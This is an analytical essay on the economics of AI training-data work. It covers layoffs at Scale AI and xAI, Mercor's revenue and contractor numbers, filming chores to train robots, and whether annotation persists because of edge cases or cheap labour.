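When Meta bought its stake in Scale AI in June 2025, other developers had good reason to leave. A vendor sees its clients' unreleased models, grading rubrics and some of their plans, and Meta competes with most of Scale AI's clients. Sacra reports that Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale AI that year but pulled back. OpenAI left too, although Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that it had already started leaving because it wanted more specialised data.

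In July 2025 Scale AI cut about 200 employees, or 14 percent of its staff, and 500 contractors, according to GovTech's *Bay Area AI Company Cuts Staffing Following $14.3B Meta Investment*. Jason Droege, who had taken over from Wang, blamed excessive bureaucracy and "shifts in market demand" in a memo quoted in OODA Loop's *Scale AI to cut 14% of staff following Meta investment*. Several freelancers on Scale's Outlier platform said their workloads were thinning and their pay had fallen, according to Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*.

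Scale AI made further cuts in December 2026, laying off dozens of employees from the team that serves the leading AI developers. Business Insider broke the story, which Faisal (2026) covers in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*. The company said it was restructuring to suit its customers' changing needs and was still investing in that business. Faisal adds that the largest developers now do more of their data work themselves. Scale AI has meanwhile turned to building custom AI systems for companies and governments, and in July it hired a chief executive from Google Cloud (Dina, 2026, *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*). Faisal reports that the company aims for more than $1 billion in revenue in 2026.

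In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 annotators, roughly a third of the team that trained its chatbot, Grok. They worked on xAI's own product, so the loss of a client can't explain the cuts. Business Insider reported that the cuts fell on generalists and that xAI planned to have ten times as many specialists. Software may have taken over some of the generalists' tasks, but xAI may also have decided that their labels were no longer worth paying for.

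The clearest case of automation is still Covalen in Dublin, because Meta had announced beforehand that better AI would reduce its use of outside suppliers. Even there, Meta had an incentive to credit AI, because better AI appeals to investors more than a cheaper supplier does.

When a vendor loses work, the cause may be automation or a client's move to another vendor. Total purchases of one type of label, such as boxes around cars, could be used to tell which. Automation should reduce the total across all vendors, while a client's move would leave it unchanged. Neither the vendors nor their clients publish these totals.

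### The vendors that are growing

While Scale AI was cutting staff, Mercor grew quickly. Financial documents seen by The Information show that it took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that its annualised revenue had passed $2 billion by June, double the rate of four months earlier. It grew despite losing Meta's business because of a data breach (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

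Mercor's growth has created fewer jobs than its publicity suggests. Brendan Foody, who runs the company with a co-founder, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that it has more than five million experts in its network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". At two-thirds of $2 billion a year, the contractors' share is $1.33 billion, or about $267 for each of the five million. Most of them must earn nothing in a typical year. At $50 an hour, the same money would pay for about 13,000 full-time jobs.

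Other vendors of expert work are doing well too, though less is known about them. Advisor Perspectives reports that Surge AI was valued at $25 billion in 2025. Handshake, a careers site for students, now also sells training data, and its advertised rates for medical experts are among the highest. High valuations and rates show that investors and clients expect expert work to be valuable, but they don't measure how many hours of it there are.

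Mercor now wants to sell to ordinary companies, and it justifies this with a version of the argument from edge cases. Its other co-chief executive, Adarsh Hiremath, told Riley that a model can do well on public tests and still fail on the "systems, policies and edge cases" of a particular business. One shop may refund a late return for a regular customer, while another refuses all late returns. No model, however capable, can predict a shop's policy in advance, because each shop sets its own. Foody adds that the United States has more than 800 occupations, each with tasks on which nobody has yet tested a model.

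This is a good reason to expect a continuing need for human knowledge, but supplying it may not take many people. A shop's refund policy, for example, might take one employee an afternoon to write down. If 10,000 companies each needed five experts for four weeks a year to write tests and check the results, that would be 200,000 weeks of work, or about 4,000 full-time jobs.

Mercor's forecasts also suggest that a smaller share of its revenue will go to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and it expects 56 percent by 2030, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article based on The Information's reporting. Direct costs, which are mostly contractors' pay, would therefore fall from about 67 percent of revenue to 44 percent. Revenue would have to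 grow by about half to keep contractors' total pay the same.

Simulated software may be one reason for this. Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that had recreated hundreds of office programs for AI agents to practise on. People have to build each simulation, but an agent can then use it a million times without anyone rating its work. Foody nevertheless told Advisor Perspectives that he plans to expand the contractor base "by many orders of magnitude". Mercor had about 30,000 active contractors at the time, so an increase of four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as many, would mean 300 million people.

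### Filming people to train robots

Robots have created a new kind of demand for data work. Chatbots can learn from the enormous amount of writing on the internet, but little online shows a robot exactly how to move its hands, so developers pay people to wear cameras while they do ordinary chores. In November 2025 the *Los Angeles Times* described a man in southern India who folded hand towels hundreds of times a day with a camera on his forehead.

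Filming the towels is strictly data collection, and annotation begins when someone marks when his fingers grip the cloth. But a robot can learn by imitating a recording of someone folding a towel well, much as a chatbot learns by imitating a well-written answer. The two kinds of work also go to similar people through similar vendors. Mercor's website already lists robotics among its services.

This is the best current support for Gray and Suri's claim that solving one problem leads to work on the next. DePue thinks AI for physical work is about three years behind AI for office work, so demand could rise for some time.

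It is much less clear how many people this filming will employ. A developer that wants 100,000 hours of filmed chores needs only 50 people working full-time for a year, plus others to check and label the footage. If robots need 100 million hours, that becomes 50,000 people. Filming has one advantage over labelling as a source of jobs, because a person can't record an hour of footage in less than an hour. However, one recording can train any number of robots, and robots that already fold towels can record themselves doing it.

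### Who gets the remaining work

Even if total hours held steady, many annotators would lose their jobs as the work moved to other people. At Scale AI, the type of work partly depended on the country. Fast Company Middle East reported that Outlier, Scale's platform for training chatbots, had paid tens of thousands of freelancers hundreds of millions of dollars in about a year. Scale's smaller platform, Remotasks, still focused on images and self-driving cars and mostly used people outside the United States. As developers moved their spending from images to chatbots, more of it went to Americans.

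Then chatbots improved, and annotators needed more than general knowledge of American life. *Feeding the machine*, an article from The Verge, notes that judging medical advice takes someone with medical training. Sacra reports that developers now want smaller groups of verified experts rather than the large general workforce that made Scale AI successful.

Few annotators can follow the work from one stage to the next. Joe's students in Nairobi could learn to draw boxes around motorcycles in two weeks, but they couldn't qualify as American tax lawyers in that time. Many annotators elsewhere have degrees, including most of those surveyed in Egypt, but a client that wants to sell an AI accountant in the United States needs people who know American accounting. Egyptian accountants would benefit if developers invested as much in models for Egypt, but the market there is much smaller.

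Some jobs split into smaller tasks instead of moving. Erik Duhaime, who runs the medical annotation company Centaur Labs, told Dzieza that AI tends to divide work among specialised programs and equally specialised people. A program might be able to detect cancer only in one type of scan from one type of machine. Someone then has to check that it receives the right scans, and perhaps someone else checks its findings before another program writes the report. Radiologists still have work in this example, but their tasks are narrower, and a hospital could give some of those tasks to people with less training and lower pay.

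The experts who gain may not gain for long either. According to Longreads' summary of Dzieza's 2026 article, the industry takes what it needs from one profession, then moves on to the next. A vendor can stay in business for decades this way, even though each lawyer or screenwriter gets only a few months of work.

### Whether experts are next

Dzieza observed in 2023 that whenever AI had made one form of annotation obsolete, demand for a more sophisticated form had increased. This has remained true since, as simple ratings have been followed by work on rubrics and simulated companies. But the pattern has held for only a few rounds and could end, particularly once no harder human skills are left to move on to.

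DePue argues that data becomes more valuable as models approach human performance, because one failed step can ruin a whole job. If a job has 100 steps and a model does each correctly 99 percent of the time, it completes the job without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. Raising the accuracy per step to 99.9 percent increases that to 90 percent, and raising it to 99.99 percent increases it to 99 percent. Only the last of these levels might let an employer stop checking the work, so the data that gets a model there could be worth a great deal, even if it covers only unusual cases.

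The calculation assumes that the model never corrects its own mistakes. A person who mistypes a figure at step 12 often finds the error at step 30, and agents can check their work too. The more reliably they do so, the less a failure at any single step matters, and the less an employer gains from labels for rare steps.

The main disagreement is over whether models need examples of each skill. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ryan Greenblatt*, writes that data from human experts underlies most of today's progress in AI. If that is true, developers will have to work through the 800 occupations more or less one by one. A reply, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, rejects the idea that a model learns a task only from many checkable examples of it. If skills carry over, experts in a few fields could supply enough data for many others, and most of the 800 occupations might never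 need their own annotators.

Both sides have evidence. Training on maths problems needs few human ratings, and the skills it teaches are useful elsewhere. But the leading models barely beat chance when Baig and colleagues asked them to choose between research proposals, so skill at maths does not automatically bring good judgement.

Wang takes a position between the two. In ChinaTalk's *Scale’s Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*, he said that developers need a mixture of human and synthetic data. A financial analyst's spreadsheets are easy to collect, he said, but they leave out most of the thinking behind them. An expert has to write that thinking down, at least until models can learn it by working beside the analyst. A reader of DePue's article suggested models that learn this way, inside the company that uses them. The analyst would still teach the model by correcting its drafts, but she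 would do so as part of her ordinary job, and no vendor would pay her for it.

### Whether people are simply cheaper

People may also still do this work because annotators cost less than the engineers who would have to build and maintain software to replace them, even if software could already do much of it.

Suppose a labelling tool would cost $200,000 to build and would save 50,000 hours of human work. At Joe's $1.25 an hour, the company would save $62,500 in wages and lose money on the tool. At $15 an hour, it would save $750,000. People would keep doing the task in Kenya but not in the United States, though it is equally hard in both countries.

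Low pay and the ease of moving work between countries fit this explanation well, and so does the fact that most of the shirts and cars annotators label are ordinary. But a new model also needs ordinary examples first, so the labeling of ordinary shirts is weak evidence for the explanation unless a good model for shirts already exists.

Cheap labour can't explain why developers hire experts, because a developer that pays a doctor $180 an hour can also afford an engineer. It also explains less about basic work as models become cheaper. At $1.25 an hour, a 30-second label costs about one cent. ChatGPT's labels in the 2023 comparison with Mechanical Turk workers cost less than a third of that, so people are no longer the cheaper option for sorting short texts, even at very low wages. Complicated video scenes are different because a person may still have to correct the model's labels.

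The two accounts predict different responses to a pay rise. If clients use people because they are cheap, a large rise should lead them to automate the task or move it to another country. If they use people because models fail at the task, they can't automate it, so they would have to move it or pay more. Google's raters at Appen won their rise and lost the contract a year later, but Google gave the work to new suppliers, which suggests it still needed people for the task. One contract is weak evidence, though, and the raters' work took more judgement than drawing boxes does.

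A more direct test would be to run the best available model on a random sample of the items a vendor sends to annotators. If the model labels nearly all of them as well as careful people do, the work exists because the labour is cheap or because nobody has automated it yet. If the model fails on a large share, the edge-case account is right about that task. Changes in annotators' hours over time would also help distinguish the explanations. Under the edge-case account, hours should jump when a robotaxi company enters its first snowy city, then decline as the software learns. If cheap labour is the reason for the work, hours should stay steady until wages rise or software becomes cheaper. Vendors have the records to check this, but publishing them would show clients which labels they could stop buying.
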